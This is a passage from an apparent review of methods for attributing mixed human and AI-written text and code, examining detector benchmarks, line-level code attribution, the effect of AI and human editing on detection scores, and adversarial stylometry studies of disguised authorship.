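| Text | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 83 | 75 |
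| Reviews | 80 | 73 |
| Scientific abstracts | 72 | 71 |
| Wikipedia | 62 | 60 |

Here the change of subject mattered more than the change of model, although accuracy fell to between 48% and 56% on texts that GPT-2 had completed. DeBERTa did better in Su and colleagues' tests. Its sentence F1 stayed at 0.90 or higher when they withheld one kind of text or one model from training, but it transferred poorly to a collection that mixed human and AI text by a different procedure. It had probably learned, in part, how its training dataset was made, which would not help with a real document.

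*SenFlow* (2026) introduces MOSAIC, a benchmark in which models replace several separate blocks of a human document. A filter keeps the documents' average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, within 0.4 points of the originals'. This is meant to stop detectors from finding the AI sentences just by looking for unusually predictable ones. The SenFlow detector instead connects each sentence to its neighbours and to sentences with similar meanings.

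### What a highlighted sentence means

Commercial tools show such judgements as highlighted text, but not every highlight concerns AI. A traditional plagiarism report, such as Turnitin's, highlights passages that closely resemble material in a database, so it may miss sentences newly generated by a model and highlight quotations the human author chose. Turnitin has also offered AI detection, but Teja and colleagues cite evaluations that found its detector and GPTZero unreliable, especially on paraphrased text.

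GPTZero told users in 2023 that it highlighted sentences "likely written by AI" and gave a probability for the whole text. Zeng and colleagues tested it on an essay with three sentences by a student followed by four from ChatGPT. GPTZero gave a 51% probability that AI had written the text and highlighted no sentences. Across their test essays, the boundaries implied by its sentence labels had an F1 of 0.20, hardly better than the 0.17 for random guesses. A reviewer using that version could not have safely assumed that a person wrote an unhighlighted sentence.

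GPTZero also did poorly on the more recent *DAMASHA* test. It found 22% of the AI passages at the loosest overlap setting, 14% at 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.9. Six out of seven texts in that collection are altered copies, so these figures probably understate its performance on ordinary mixed text.

Pangram's many false positives on the texts that Dycke and colleagues recorded show the opposite risk. Those texts switched between person and model so frequently that a detector using neighbouring sentences as evidence may often have classified a person's sentence partly by the model's words around it.

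## Attributing single lines of code

Lines of code are shorter than most sentences, and a model often writes only two or three at a time. Few researchers have measured attribution in passages this short. Detectors do well when the model wrote one long, unbroken run of lines, but do little better than guessing when its lines are scattered through a person's file.

### A label for every line

HybridCodeAuthorship is the main benchmark with labels for single lines. Patterson and colleagues started with 4,814 Python files from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code from 2019, before language models could have written much of it. In each file, a model picked self-contained pieces of code to replace, aiming for a share of the file that the team varied from 10% to 100%. It swapped each piece for a comment describing what the code did, then wrote new code from those comments with the rest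 of the file in view. In the payments file, it might replace the loop with the comment "add up the payments for the chosen month" and then write its own loop.

Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120b did this. The team left a tenth of the files unchanged so that a detector couldn't rely on every file being mixed. The resulting 10,488 files came from 4,196 of the originals and contain 2.8 million lines. The team compared them with the originals and labeled 17% of the lines as AI. It also marked 31% of all lines as trivial, such as blank lines, lone brackets and simple comments.

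Like real mixed code, the files have short stretches of AI-written code among human lines. But no programmer chose among the model's suggestions or corrected them, and some of the model's code broke the program. About 39% of the original files passed their projects' tests (many old projects no longer run), compared with 29% of the altered files. A programmer would probably have fixed or rejected some of the code that broke the program.

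### Two detectors close to guessing

Patterson and colleagues tried two existing detectors. One is DroidDetect, which Orel, Paul and colleagues (*Droid*, 2025) trained on DroidCollection, their set of more than a million code samples. The other, AIGCode Detector, makes small changes to a piece of code and measures how predictable the original and altered versions are to a language model. The table gives precision, recall and F1 on single lines.

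| Lines | DroidDetect | AIGCode Detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b, nontrivial | 0.27 / 0.99 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.55 / 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, trivial | 0.20 / 0.99 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.57 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3, nontrivial | 0.20 / 0.99 / 0.33 | 0.53 / 0.55 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3, trivial | 0.05 / 0.98 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.56 / 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout, nontrivial | 0.06 / 0.99 / 0.12 | 0.51 / 0.56 / 0.43 |
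| Llama 4 Scout, trivial | 0.02 / 0.98 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.53 / 0.43 |

DroidDetect caught nearly all of the AI lines because it flagged nearly all lines. Flagging every line would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 17%, the share of AI lines in the whole benchmark. DroidDetect's precision averages about 15% if we weight trivial and nontrivial lines by how common they are and assume that the three models contributed similar numbers of lines. It may flag so many lines because it was trained on DroidCollection, whose samples have at least six lines, and not on single lines.

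AIGCode Detector's figures look better, but they can't be for the AI lines alone. F1 for a single class always lies between precision and recall, yet in five of the six rows it is below both. This can happen when the figures are averaged over the human and AI classes. Averaging would also explain the last row, where, judging by DroidDetect's precision, only about 2% of the lines were AI. A detector that guessed at random would have a precision of about 2% on the AI lines and 98% on the human lines, which average to the reported 50%.

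If these figures are class averages, recall is the easiest to interpret, because guessing gives 0.50 however many lines the model wrote. AIGCode Detector's recall was between 0.53 and 0.57. On the same assumption, its best F1 of 0.56, which Patterson and colleagues report as the top result, is a macro F1, and labelling every line "human" would score about 0.45. DroidDetect's F1 seems to cover only the AI class, so the two columns aren't comparable.

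The 0.56 also comes from lines the team marked as trivial. The best score on nontrivial lines is 0.53, possibly because the trivial lines include comments, which are unusually informative.

Patterson and colleagues also joined consecutive lines by the same author into chunks and scored those. This gave the detector the correct boundaries and more text to judge, yet the best F1 fell to 0.48. They connect this with an earlier finding that this type of detector's accuracy depends on text length.

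### Two adapters on one model

Neither of those detectors was designed for single lines. Xu built one that was, and it estimates the log-likelihood ratio almost directly.

Xu starts with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small language model for code, and keeps its parameters fixed while training two adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change the model's predictions. One adapter learns to predict the next token in 6,001 files written by models, and the other in 6,001 human files with the same purposes. To make each AI file, one model summarised a human file as a specification, and another wrote a new file from the specification without access to the original, so the adapters couldn't simply learn what a rewrite looks like.

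Each token in a questioned file then gets a score:

$$s_t = \log p_{\text{AI}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{human}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose a line begins with the name `monthly_total`, to which the AI adapter gives a probability of 0.4 and the human adapter 0.1. The score is log 4, or 1.39, which suggests a model wrote it. The equals sign after it might get 0.99 from one adapter and 0.98 from the other, for a score of 0.01. A rare product code that gets 0.001 from both adapters scores 0. A detector that used only one probability would wrongly treat the code's rarity as strong evidence of a human author.

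The subtraction matters a great deal. On whole files, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.84, while the AI adapter's probabilities alone reached 0.52.

Single tokens are too noisy to label, so Xu adds a small neural network, the line head. It reads several measurements for every token, forwards and backwards through the file, and gives each line a probability of being AI-written. A similar block head does this for blocks of 8 or 16 lines. Xu trained both heads on 1,582 files in which AI had continued the code or filled a gap, along with the human originals. The typical stretch of AI code was 20 lines long. To score a whole file, the system averages its token, block or line scores.

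### Long runs and scattered lines

Xu tested the line head on three kinds of mixing. The fifth column below follows from the recall, F1 and AI share that Xu reports. The last column is the F1 of a detector that flags every line.

| Kind of mixing | Typical AI run | AI share of lines | AUROC | Human lines wrongly flagged | Recall | F1 | F1 if all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a file | One long run at the end | 52% | 0.927 | 24% | 91% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
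| Filling gaps | About 8 lines | 45% | 0.695 | 27% | 55% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Refactoring in place | 2 lines | 33% | 0.599 | 47% | 61% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

When a model continued a file, the head distinguished the AI lines from the human ones well. In refactored files, it flagged 61% of the AI lines and 47% of the human lines as AI-written, and its F1 was slightly lower than if it had flagged every line.

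The head's training data included no refactored files, so short runs may not be the only reason it does poorly on them. Xu also grouped just the continued and gap-filled files, the kinds used in training, by the median length of their AI runs. The block head's AUROC on 8-line blocks was 0.54 for runs of up to four lines, 0.62 for five to nine, 0.72 for 10 to 24, and 0.90 for 25 or more. Short runs are therefore hard to detect even in the kinds of files used in training.

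Knowing where the runs are would help only a little. Xu averaged the token scores over the lines the model had written and compared this with the average for the same stretch of the human original. For runs of up to four lines, the AUROC was only 0.56. The payments file's runs of two to five lines fall mostly in this range. Programmers' fragments of similar length were much easier to attribute, but the classifier in those tests had samples of each candidate's code, and a model filling a gap adapts to the code around it.

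Evidence scattered across a file can still add up. With a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of human files, the average token score detected 31% of refactored files, 12% of continued ones and 6% of gap-filled ones. Refactored files were the easiest to identify as mixed, even though their AI lines were the hardest to find. The same cutoff detected 74% to 80% of files written entirely by a model.

### Comparing 0.625 with 0.56

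Xu also ran the line head on HybridCodeAuthorship without further training and reports an F1 of 0.625, "above the 56" that Patterson and colleagues give as their best. The two numbers measure different things. Patterson and colleagues scored lines, and their figure appears to average the human and AI classes. Xu scored 229,158 "attribution runs" instead of the benchmark's 2.8 million lines, and reports F1 for the AI class alone.

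These runs are apparently stretches of consecutive lines by one author. If so, human and AI runs alternate within a file, and a file can have at most one more human run than AI runs. At least 48% of the runs must then be AI, although only 17% of the lines are. Flagging every run as AI would give an F1 of about 0.65, which is higher than 0.625.

The line head's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the AI share, was 0.589. CodeBERT, a code classifier that Xu trained on the same files as a baseline, reached 0.666, and AIGCode Detector reached 0.646. The line head did better at a strict cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of human runs, catching 10.6% of the AI runs, compared with 6.1% for CodeBERT and 1.4% for AIGCode Detector. Xu acknowledges that every method stays near chance at this level.

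### False alarms on older human code

Xu measured false positives on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. The different versions of the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files and about 9–10% of the blocks. The line head wrongly flagged 17.33% of nearly two million lines.

Part of this difference comes from the cutoffs. Xu set the file cutoff to allow 1% false positives, but chose the line cutoff for the best F1 on mixed files, which favours catching more AI lines. A stricter line cutoff would reduce the false alarms but miss most of the AI lines, as the 10.6% on HybridCodeAuthorship suggests. The rest of the difference comes from averaging. A few dozen human lines with high scores barely change the average of a long file, but each one is an error when the detector labels individual lines.

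The false-positive rate also varies by programming language. The average token score wrongly flagged 0.16% of Go files and 1.42% of PHP files, so a single cutoff for all languages would wrongly flag some programmers more often than others. In mixed files, the line head's false-positive rate was higher still, between 24% and 47%, possibly because it uses neighbouring lines as evidence and the model often wrote those lines.

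### Comments carry much of the evidence

Xu scored files using only some of their tokens to find out which ones the detector relies on. These results are for whole files, with recall measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Tokens scored | AUROC, all files | AUROC, mixed files | Recall, all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.837 | 0.707 | 47.1% |
| All except comments | 0.802 | 0.688 | 21.4% |
| Comments only | 0.787 | 0.638 | 22.9% |
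| Code tokens only | 0.744 | 0.645 | 6.4% |

Without comments, the AUROC drops only slightly, but recall at the strict cutoff falls by more than half, so comments apparently provide many of the clearest cases. This is probably because writers can choose their words freely in comments, while syntax and the surrounding variables determine much of the code.

Xu didn't repeat this test on single lines. But many short runs of code contain no comment, which leaves only the kind of token that gave the worst results in the table. The detector therefore has the least evidence to use when a reviewer asks about two lines inside a loop.

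### Layout and automatic formatters

Studies disagree about how much the layout of code reveals. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on samples from DroidCollection. The best one used simple measurements of each sample and had an AUROC of 0.995. The most useful measurements were average indentation in spaces, average indentation in tabs and the proportion of blank lines.

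Xu's results, by contrast, suggest that the detector doesn't rely mainly on whitespace. A simple classifier that saw only whitespace had an average AUROC of 0.60 across the different kinds of AI files, and 0.50 on gap-filled ones. Removing all indentation and blank lines lowered the full detector's AUROC from 0.838 to 0.802, though it slightly improved detection on gap-filled files.

The difference probably comes mostly from the data. Xu compared human files with AI files written to do the same jobs, but in a large collection, the human and AI samples can differ in source as well as author. If many human samples come from older projects that indent with tabs, a classifier can learn to recognise those projects. Xu's whitespace classifier was also simpler, and Xu notes that a more complex one could extract somewhat more.

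Many projects run an automatic formatter, which rewrites indentation, spacing and line breaks according to fixed rules. This removes any layout habits that distinguished the person from the model. *ChatGPT Code Detection* measured the effect on complete Python solutions by people and GPT-3.5. Formatting them all with Black lowered the best accuracy from 88.5% to 80.5% with layout measurements, and from 98.3% to 94.0% with measurements based on the words and symbols in the code.

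Layout remained somewhat useful after formatting because the formatter doesn't equalise everything. For example, a program with more nested loops still has more indentation. But these are properties of a whole program. In a single formatted line, the indentation depends on the line's position and the formatter sets the spacing, so the layout gives almost no evidence of who wrote it.

### Conventions and boilerplate

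A formatter affects only layout, but a project's conventions also cover names, comments, error handling and which libraries to use. Code from a person and code from a model will look more alike when both follow these conventions. Conventions can also mislead a detector trained on other projects, because it may wrongly treat an unfamiliar convention as a sign of authorship.

Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, measured how much a change of setting matters. They trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in three languages and then tested them on other languages and on other kinds of code, such as research code and general software. The scores are macro F1, averaged over all the detectors:

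| Kind of code | Language seen in training | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Programming puzzles, as in training | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Other kinds | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The detectors' performance fell more on a new kind of code than on a new language. Labelling everything "AI" would score about 0.18 on the whole test set, so the detectors may have been labelling nearly everything that way. The errors fit this explanation, because every detector called some of the same human samples AI, but no AI sample was missed by all of them. The team found no typical signs of a model in the misjudged human samples, which were unlike the human code in the training data.

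The same team examined which words mattered most and found that the detectors relied heavily on boilerplate, the standard text that a language or task requires, such as `#include` lines and the `class Solution` wrapper that puzzle websites ask for. This text shows what the task was, so it helps identify the author only if the people and models in the training data happened to do different tasks.

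On HybridCodeAuthorship, Xu found that several detectors based on predictability rated the entirely human files as more machine-like than the mixed ones, and attributes this to boilerplate. One detector had an AUROC of 0.007, so reversing its answers would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. No known difference in style is that strong, so the human files probably differ from the mixed ones in some simple way that has little to do with authorship. This is a reason to distrust any whole-file score on this benchmark, including the line head's 0.786.

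### Training on the benchmark itself

DroidCollection offers the clearest comparison between a detector trained on a benchmark and one that was not. It contains code from 43 models in seven languages, covering general software, programming puzzles and research code. In its mixed samples, a model continued a person's code, filled gaps in it or rewrote it. The collection also includes AI code designed to look human. It labels whole samples rather than single lines.

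Without training on DroidCollection, Xu's line head detected 14.5% of the samples with AI involvement at a 1% false-positive rate. After training on it, the head detected 94.0%.

Models new to the detector explain little of that gap. In Xu's own tests, where all the models worked from specifications in the same way, the detector caught 79% of the files written by models in its training data and 80% of those written by four models outside it. DroidCollection differed from Xu's files in where the code came from and how people and models had produced it. Xu concludes that most of what separates the classes in such collections is specific to how each collection was made.

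Results within DroidCollection support this. When Orel and colleagues trained a detector only on general software, its F1 (averaged across the human and AI classes, weighted by class size) was 0.99 on that kind of code, 0.54 on programming puzzles and 0.76 on research code. Training on all three kinds raised the last two scores to 0.98 and 0.88. High scores from other studies need the same caution, because each applies to its own collection. Suh, Tafreshipour and Li (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, reported a best F1 of 0.83 on whole pieces of code, and Nirob and colleagues reached 0.97 two years later.

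Mixed code is also hard to attribute because datasets define it differently. In *AICD Bench*, the best detector labelled 58% of the mixed samples as entirely AI. Most of these errors involved human programs that Llama 3.3 had rewritten. If the model chose nearly all the wording, "AI" is a defensible label, and the errors are partly due to how the benchmark defines mixed code.

Nobody has measured how much training on the right data would help with attributing single lines, since HybridCodeAuthorship has no training set. A company could try it on its own code, where the conventions, the formatter and the usual ways of working with a model would all match. It would need reliable labels for thousands of lines, which it could get only by recording whether a person or the model wrote each line as it was written.

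## What editing does to the evidence

Most of the tests described so far used new text or code from a model, placed among a person's own work. In everyday use, models more often revise. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change text the user supplied. People also revise what models write, and a document may go back and forth several times. A reviewer needs to know whether this editing leaves a trace, regardless of who counts as the author of an edited sentence.

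### A model edits a person's text

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compares generated and edited text using the same measurements. The researchers collected about 5,000 human-written Wikipedia and WikiHow articles, Reddit answers and stories, and scientific abstracts. Eight models wrote about 40,000 texts of the same kinds. Three of these models also produced 273,420 edited versions of about 1,000 of the human texts, following 31 instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to adding humour.

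Shan and colleagues described each text with 14 numbers. Eleven cover length, sentence structure, readability and the proportions of certain words and characters, such as long words and punctuation marks. The other three describe how varied or repetitive the vocabulary is. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Entropy is high when many different words appear about equally often, and burstiness is high when a few words account for much of the text.

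Generated text had a recognisable profile. On average, its lexical diversity was two standard deviations above that of human text, and its entropy was one standard deviation above. Editing did not move human text towards this profile, since diversity rose only slightly and entropy fell slightly. (The paper also reports that editing sharply reduces the share of content words. But its own breakdown by type of edit shows that share holding steady or rising for all eight types, so this result is doubtful.)

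The team then trained a simple classifier on the 14 numbers and compared it with EditLens, a neural detector that Thai and colleagues built to recognise AI editing. The table gives AUROCs for whole texts.

| Task | 14 style features | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human or generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edited or generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human or edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The style features have an AUROC of 0.80, but with a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, they catch only 34% of the edited ones, compared with 91% for EditLens.

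Edited text probably stays close to human text on these features because its content, order and much of its wording come from the draft. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *TSM-BENCH* for why model-written text on Wikipedia resembles human text more closely when the model has a narrow task such as summarising.

### What EditLens measures

The style features measure how varied a text's vocabulary is, but not which words it contains. Edited texts used "notably" 27 times as often as human texts, "consequently" 21 times as often and "additionally" six times as often. EditLens processes the words themselves, so it can learn these word preferences. It also had the advantage of a larger training set, with about 60,000 texts. The style classifier learned to recognise editing from 2,000 texts, and the edited ones all came from 20 drafts. Another advantage was that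 Shan and colleagues took their editing instructions from Thai and colleagues' list, though from a part that was not used to train EditLens.

To train EditLens, Thai and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the Pangram detector, had models edit human texts and measured how far each edit had moved the text. One of their two measures turns the draft and the edited version into embeddings and takes the distance $d$ between them. They then rescale it:

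$$\text{score} = \frac{d - 0.03}{0.15 - 0.03}$$

Any distance below 0.03 gets a score of 0 (human), and any distance above 0.15 gets a score of 1 (fully AI-generated). A distance of 0.06 gets a score of 0.25. The detector learns to predict this score from the edited text alone, because a reviewer will rarely have the draft.

Without the draft, the best prediction is an average over all the drafts that could have led to the same text. These range from clean prose that needed two corrections to rough notes that the model rewrote.

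The other measure counts how many phrases in the edited text resemble a phrase in the draft. If a model only deletes words, every remaining phrase still has a match, so the measure shows no editing even if the model cut a caveat.

EditLens gives one score for the whole text. Thai and colleagues argue that labelling single words as human or AI makes no sense when a model has paraphrased a passage, since the person and the model both contributed to all of it. Reviewers can use the score to apply a rule that allows light editing and forbids heavy editing, but not to identify which sentences the model edited.

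### How much editing it takes to show

Shan and colleagues also measured how detection changes with the amount of editing. They defined that amount as the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. The table gives the percentage of edited texts that each method classified correctly.

| Share of words changed | Edited, not human: style features | Edited, not human: EditLens | Edited, not generated: style features | Edited, not generated: EditLens |
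|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 68 | 47 | 93 | 99.8 |
| 20–40% | 81 | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| 40–60% | 87 | 96 | 93 | 71 |
| 60–80% | 89 | 99 | 94 | 46 |
| Over 80% | 81 | 98 | 92 | 41 |

The first two columns of results use different cutoffs. Judging by the two methods' overall accuracy, the style features wrongly flagged roughly 40% of human texts and EditLens about 9%, so the style features' 68% in the top row is not a real advantage.

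EditLens missed more than half of the lightly edited texts. When Shan and colleagues divided its scores into three ranges, 42% of the texts edited for grammar fell in the human range, compared with 3–5% for every other type of edit. The AUROC of 0.97 mostly reflects performance on heavier editing, because 88% of the edited texts in the collection had at least 40% of their words changed.

As the model's edits became heavier, EditLens increasingly misclassified edited text as generated, while the style features distinguished the two however much the model had changed. This could help an editor whose journal permits polishing but not generation. However, word count is one of the 14 features, and an edited text's length depends largely on the draft's, so some of this success may reflect length more than style.

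Detectors designed for fully generated text respond much less consistently to editing. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five models polish 300 human texts to different degrees, then ran 12 detectors on the resulting collection, APT-Eval. On average, the detectors flagged about 7% of the unpolished texts. The next table shows the results for three of the models when they were asked for "extremely minor" and "major" polishing. The amount of change is an edit distance from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete rewrite).

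| Model that polished | Change, extremely minor | Flagged | Change, major | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 28% | 0.65 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 27% | 0.77 | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.41 | 45% | 0.51 | 50% |

The lightest polishing roughly quadrupled the share of texts flagged. When GPT-4o changed four times as much, the average share flagged stayed almost the same. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 10.1% of texts when the request was to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was to change 75%.

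Saha and Feizi also conclude that detectors are biased against older and smaller models. The edit distances suggest that part of this apparent bias arose simply because Llama 2 edited more than instructed. When asked to change 1% of the words, it changed the text about as much as GPT-4o did when asked to change 75%. The most striking figures in the paper, such as GPTZero flagging 65% of texts after "extremely minor" polishing, come from Llama 2, so they reflect fairly heavy editing.

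Thai and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing detector scores on APT-Eval with edit distance. The correlation was 0.80 for EditLens, 0.62 for Pangram and 0.33 for both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Pangram's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so even a detector that reacts to editing may not show how much the text was edited.

In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting and insertion separately in Chinese text. Six models lightly or deeply rewrote human texts, and 17 detectors had to distinguish the results from the originals. Deep rewriting was easier to detect than light rewriting for 11 of the detectors and harder for the other six. The best AUROC was 0.76 on light rewriting and 0.80 on deep rewriting, compared with 0.98 on texts that a model had continued from a short human opening.

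For insertions, the amount of AI text had a clearer effect. SpecDetect, one of the stronger detectors, had an AUROC of 0.78 when a model had written the last 15–35% of a text and 0.85 when it had written the last 50–75%. Splitting the same amount into separate passages lowered both figures by 0.02 or 0.03. Yang and colleagues also tested how well a DeBERTa detector with a CRF could find the boundary between human and AI text. Its boundary F1 was 0.341 with the larger share of AI text and 0.004 with the smaller share, for which it reported no boundary in 71% of the texts.

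### Which words the model changed

A detector that locates edits needs labels for individual words. Bao and colleagues created them for MixDetect by aligning each draft with its edited version. They first matched runs of identical words, then paired the remaining words between those runs by similarity of meaning in context, keeping the pairs in the same order in both versions.

MixDetect learns to predict, for each word of the finished text, how likely it is that a model edited the word and how large the edit was if so (its intensity). Suppose a draft reads "Sales fell in May, although only in the north", and a model changes it to "Sales declined sharply in May". "Sales", "in" and "May" stay the same. "Declined" replaces "fell", and its intensity is 1 minus the similarity of the two words, perhaps 0.2. "Sharply" has no counterpart in the draft, so it is an insertion with an intensity of 1.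 The deleted clause about the north gets no label.

Its AUROC of 0.885 for single words comes from comparing pairs of edited and unedited words from the whole test set. The two words in a pair usually come from different texts, so a detector can do well just by recognising which texts a model has edited. For example, a test set might contain two ten-word texts, one entirely human and one in which a model changed eight words. If a detector gives every word in the first text a score of 0.1 and every word in the second a score of 0.9, its scores don't show which words in the second text were edited. Its AUROC is still 0.92, because ten of the 12 unedited words are in the human text.

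Bao and colleagues also computed average precision within each text. They ranked the text's words by score, calculated the precision at each edited word, and averaged the results. MixDetect scored 0.68, compared with 0.84 when they pooled the words from all texts. Ranking words at random gives an average precision close to the share of edited words. A score of 0.68 would therefore be far above chance for a text in which a model changed a tenth of the words, but barely above chance for one in which it changed two-thirds.

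The size of an edit is harder to predict than its location. Among substituted words, predicted and actual intensities correlated at only 0.38. The average predictions were still in the right order, at 0.59 for small substitutions, 0.73 for large ones and 0.82 for insertions.

### A person edits the model's text

Bao and colleagues tested MixDetect on LAMP, a collection of AI-generated passages that professional writers had edited, with the edited regions marked. After editing, the score for the whole passage fell in 97% of cases. Word scores fell by an average of 0.309 in the edited regions and 0.106 in the regions the writers had left alone.

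The second figure matters for attribution because the model's words in those regions were unchanged. MixDetect scores each word in context, so replacing a stiff sentence with a natural one also makes the sentences around it look more human. A low score on a sentence is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote or even edited it.

The changes in score distinguished edited from unedited regions with an AUROC of 0.77, but calculating them requires both versions of the text, and a reviewer who had both could compare them directly.

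Less thorough editing has a less consistent effect. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) collects model responses edited by experts. Toloka, a data company involved in the project, says the editors checked facts, corrected grammar and phrasing, and added personal touches. Their edits lowered MixDetect's score in only 67% of cases, or 70% for a version also trained on fully generated text. EditLens's score fell more often, in 89% of cases, but Thai and colleagues tested it on only two kinds of task, leaving out those such as rewriting and summarising, where the model's response was already based on human text. EditLens's score fell by an average of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the change was much smaller than that for many texts.

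Revision alone does not seem to change MixDetect's scores. Bao and colleagues scored 86 human drafts before and after people revised them, and the average stayed at 0.011. When a model edited the same drafts, the average was 0.594, and every AI-edited version scored higher than both human versions.

The two detectors respond differently when a model edits text that a model wrote. EditLens's score fell by 0.05 on average, compared with a rise of 0.38 when a model edited human text. MixDetect's score rose by 0.03 to 0.16, depending on the detector version, the editing model and the instruction. Each team treats its own result as correct. Thai and colleagues hold that fully generated text has no human writing left to displace, while Bao and colleagues hold that more AI editing should raise the score.

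### Two rounds of revision

There is little evidence on repeated revision. Thai and colleagues had a model edit human texts five times in a row and found that EditLens's average score rose after every edit. No published test appears to alternate between human and model revisions, and Yang and colleagues leave more complex collaboration and feedback loops to future research. The effects of such alternation can therefore only be estimated from studies of single steps.

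In the first round of edits to the analyst's report, for example, the model lightly corrected six paragraphs, rephrased most of another three, and rewrote one, adding a claim. If the paragraphs are equally long and these edits changed about 5%, 50% and 100% of their words respectively, the model changed about 28% of the report. EditLens recognised 88% of texts with this much editing, so a reviewer using it would probably learn that a model had been involved.

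Finding the affected paragraphs would be harder. The rewritten paragraph and the three rephrased ones might stand out from the six lightly edited ones, though a single paragraph provides less evidence than the whole texts in Shan and colleagues' table. Most of the small corrections would go unnoticed. The added claim would be hard to find within its paragraph, because MixDetect's average intensity for inserted words is only slightly higher than for large substitutions. If the model had also deleted a qualification, neither detector would show the deletion.

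In the second round, the analyst goes through the rewritten paragraph by hand, puts the added claim into their own words and leaves the sentences around it alone. Suppose every word in that paragraph had scored 0.75, and the detector flags words above 0.65. If the scores fall by the averages from LAMP, the claim drops to 0.44 and the untouched sentences drop to 0.64. The whole paragraph loses its flag, although the model wrote most of it and the claim is still the model's idea. (The analyst isn't trying to hide anything; someone rewriting to deceive could go further.)

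The three rephrased paragraphs have not changed, so reviewers would probably still notice that the report had been edited. As with refactored code, they may find it easier to tell that a model was involved than to tell where. But the paragraph that most needs checking is now one of those they are least likely to suspect.

If the analyst then asked the model for a final proofread, that alone might leave too little trace to detect. A fuller polish would probably raise the scores again, including those of sentences the analyst had written by hand. The reviewer would have stronger evidence that a model had worked on the report, but would find it harder to tell which paragraphs the model had rewritten, because the scores would differ less between paragraphs.

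## Deliberate disguise and imitation

The analyst in that example only wanted to improve the report. Someone who wants to mislead a reviewer can keep editing until the evidence points to the wrong author. Adversarial stylometry is the study of such deception and of how well attribution methods withstand it.

### Hiding an author and imitating another

Obfuscation means writing or altering a text so that nobody can recognise its author, and imitation means making it look like a particular other author's work. When the only candidates are a person and a model, the two aims are nearly the same, because a detector that fails to recognise the model's text will label it human.

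If a submitter passes off a model's lines as their own, a reviewer who planned to read the model's code closely will not do so for the lines that most need it, and an editor may accept a false disclosure. People can also blame a model for human text. A programmer could attribute a faulty line to a coding tool, or someone could add a model-like paragraph to a colleague's report and expose the colleague to an accusation of undisclosed AI use. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) describes imitation as an attack whose victim is the imitated author, but when that author is a model, the victim is whoever signed the work.

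### Untrained writers against attribution software

For *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) recruited 45 people online who were neither professional writers nor familiar with stylometry. Each supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal writing and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. They tried to hide their style while describing their neighbourhood, then imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy in an account of their day, after reading a 2,500-word excerpt. The whole task took about an hour.

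Three attribution methods were then used to identify the author of each passage. With 40 candidates, precision fell from over 80% on ordinary writing to under 10% on the disguised passages and under 5% on the imitations, according to a survey by Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022). Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Only the method with the most features (557) stayed above chance on the disguised passages. The methods attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy, depending on the method. The 557-feature method was generally about half as likely as the others to make that mistake.

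Juola and Vescovi were more hopeful in *Analyzing Stylometric Approaches to Author Obfuscation*. They tested their software on an earlier collection of disguised passages by 12 writers and reported that many of its more robust methods still worked against active deception. Wang (2023), in *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, describes a related study in which the same pair tried 160 combinations of text preparation, features and classifiers. Most did clearly better than chance when writers hid their style, but worse than chance on imitations. Wang suggests that the improvement over the first tests on this collection came from using runs of three characters, which those tests had not used. Yet Gröndahl and Asokan cite the pair's work as further evidence that disguise succeeds. Both readings are possible because a method can do better than chance and still be wrong most of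 the time.

*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) suggests that the original experiment overstated the effect of disguise. Brennan and colleagues had compared the disguised passages with people's existing writing, where several samples from one person often shared a subject, so some of the fall in accuracy may have come from the new topic. The replication added a control group, whose members described their neighbourhood without trying to hide their style. With ten candidates, the software identified the right writer 40% of the time for the control group and 20% for people who used either kind of disguise. The groups were small, with 17 to 27 writers each, but the comparison is fairer than the original.

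Having more known writing from each candidate seems to make disguised authors easier to identify. Wang describes an experiment with about 14,750 words per person, roughly twice what Brennan and colleagues had. Disguise lowered accuracy from 95% to 55%, still far above chance with 40 candidates. A reviewer of mixed work may well have that much of a colleague's earlier writing, but the questioned segment will usually be far shorter than the passages in these experiments and so provide less evidence.

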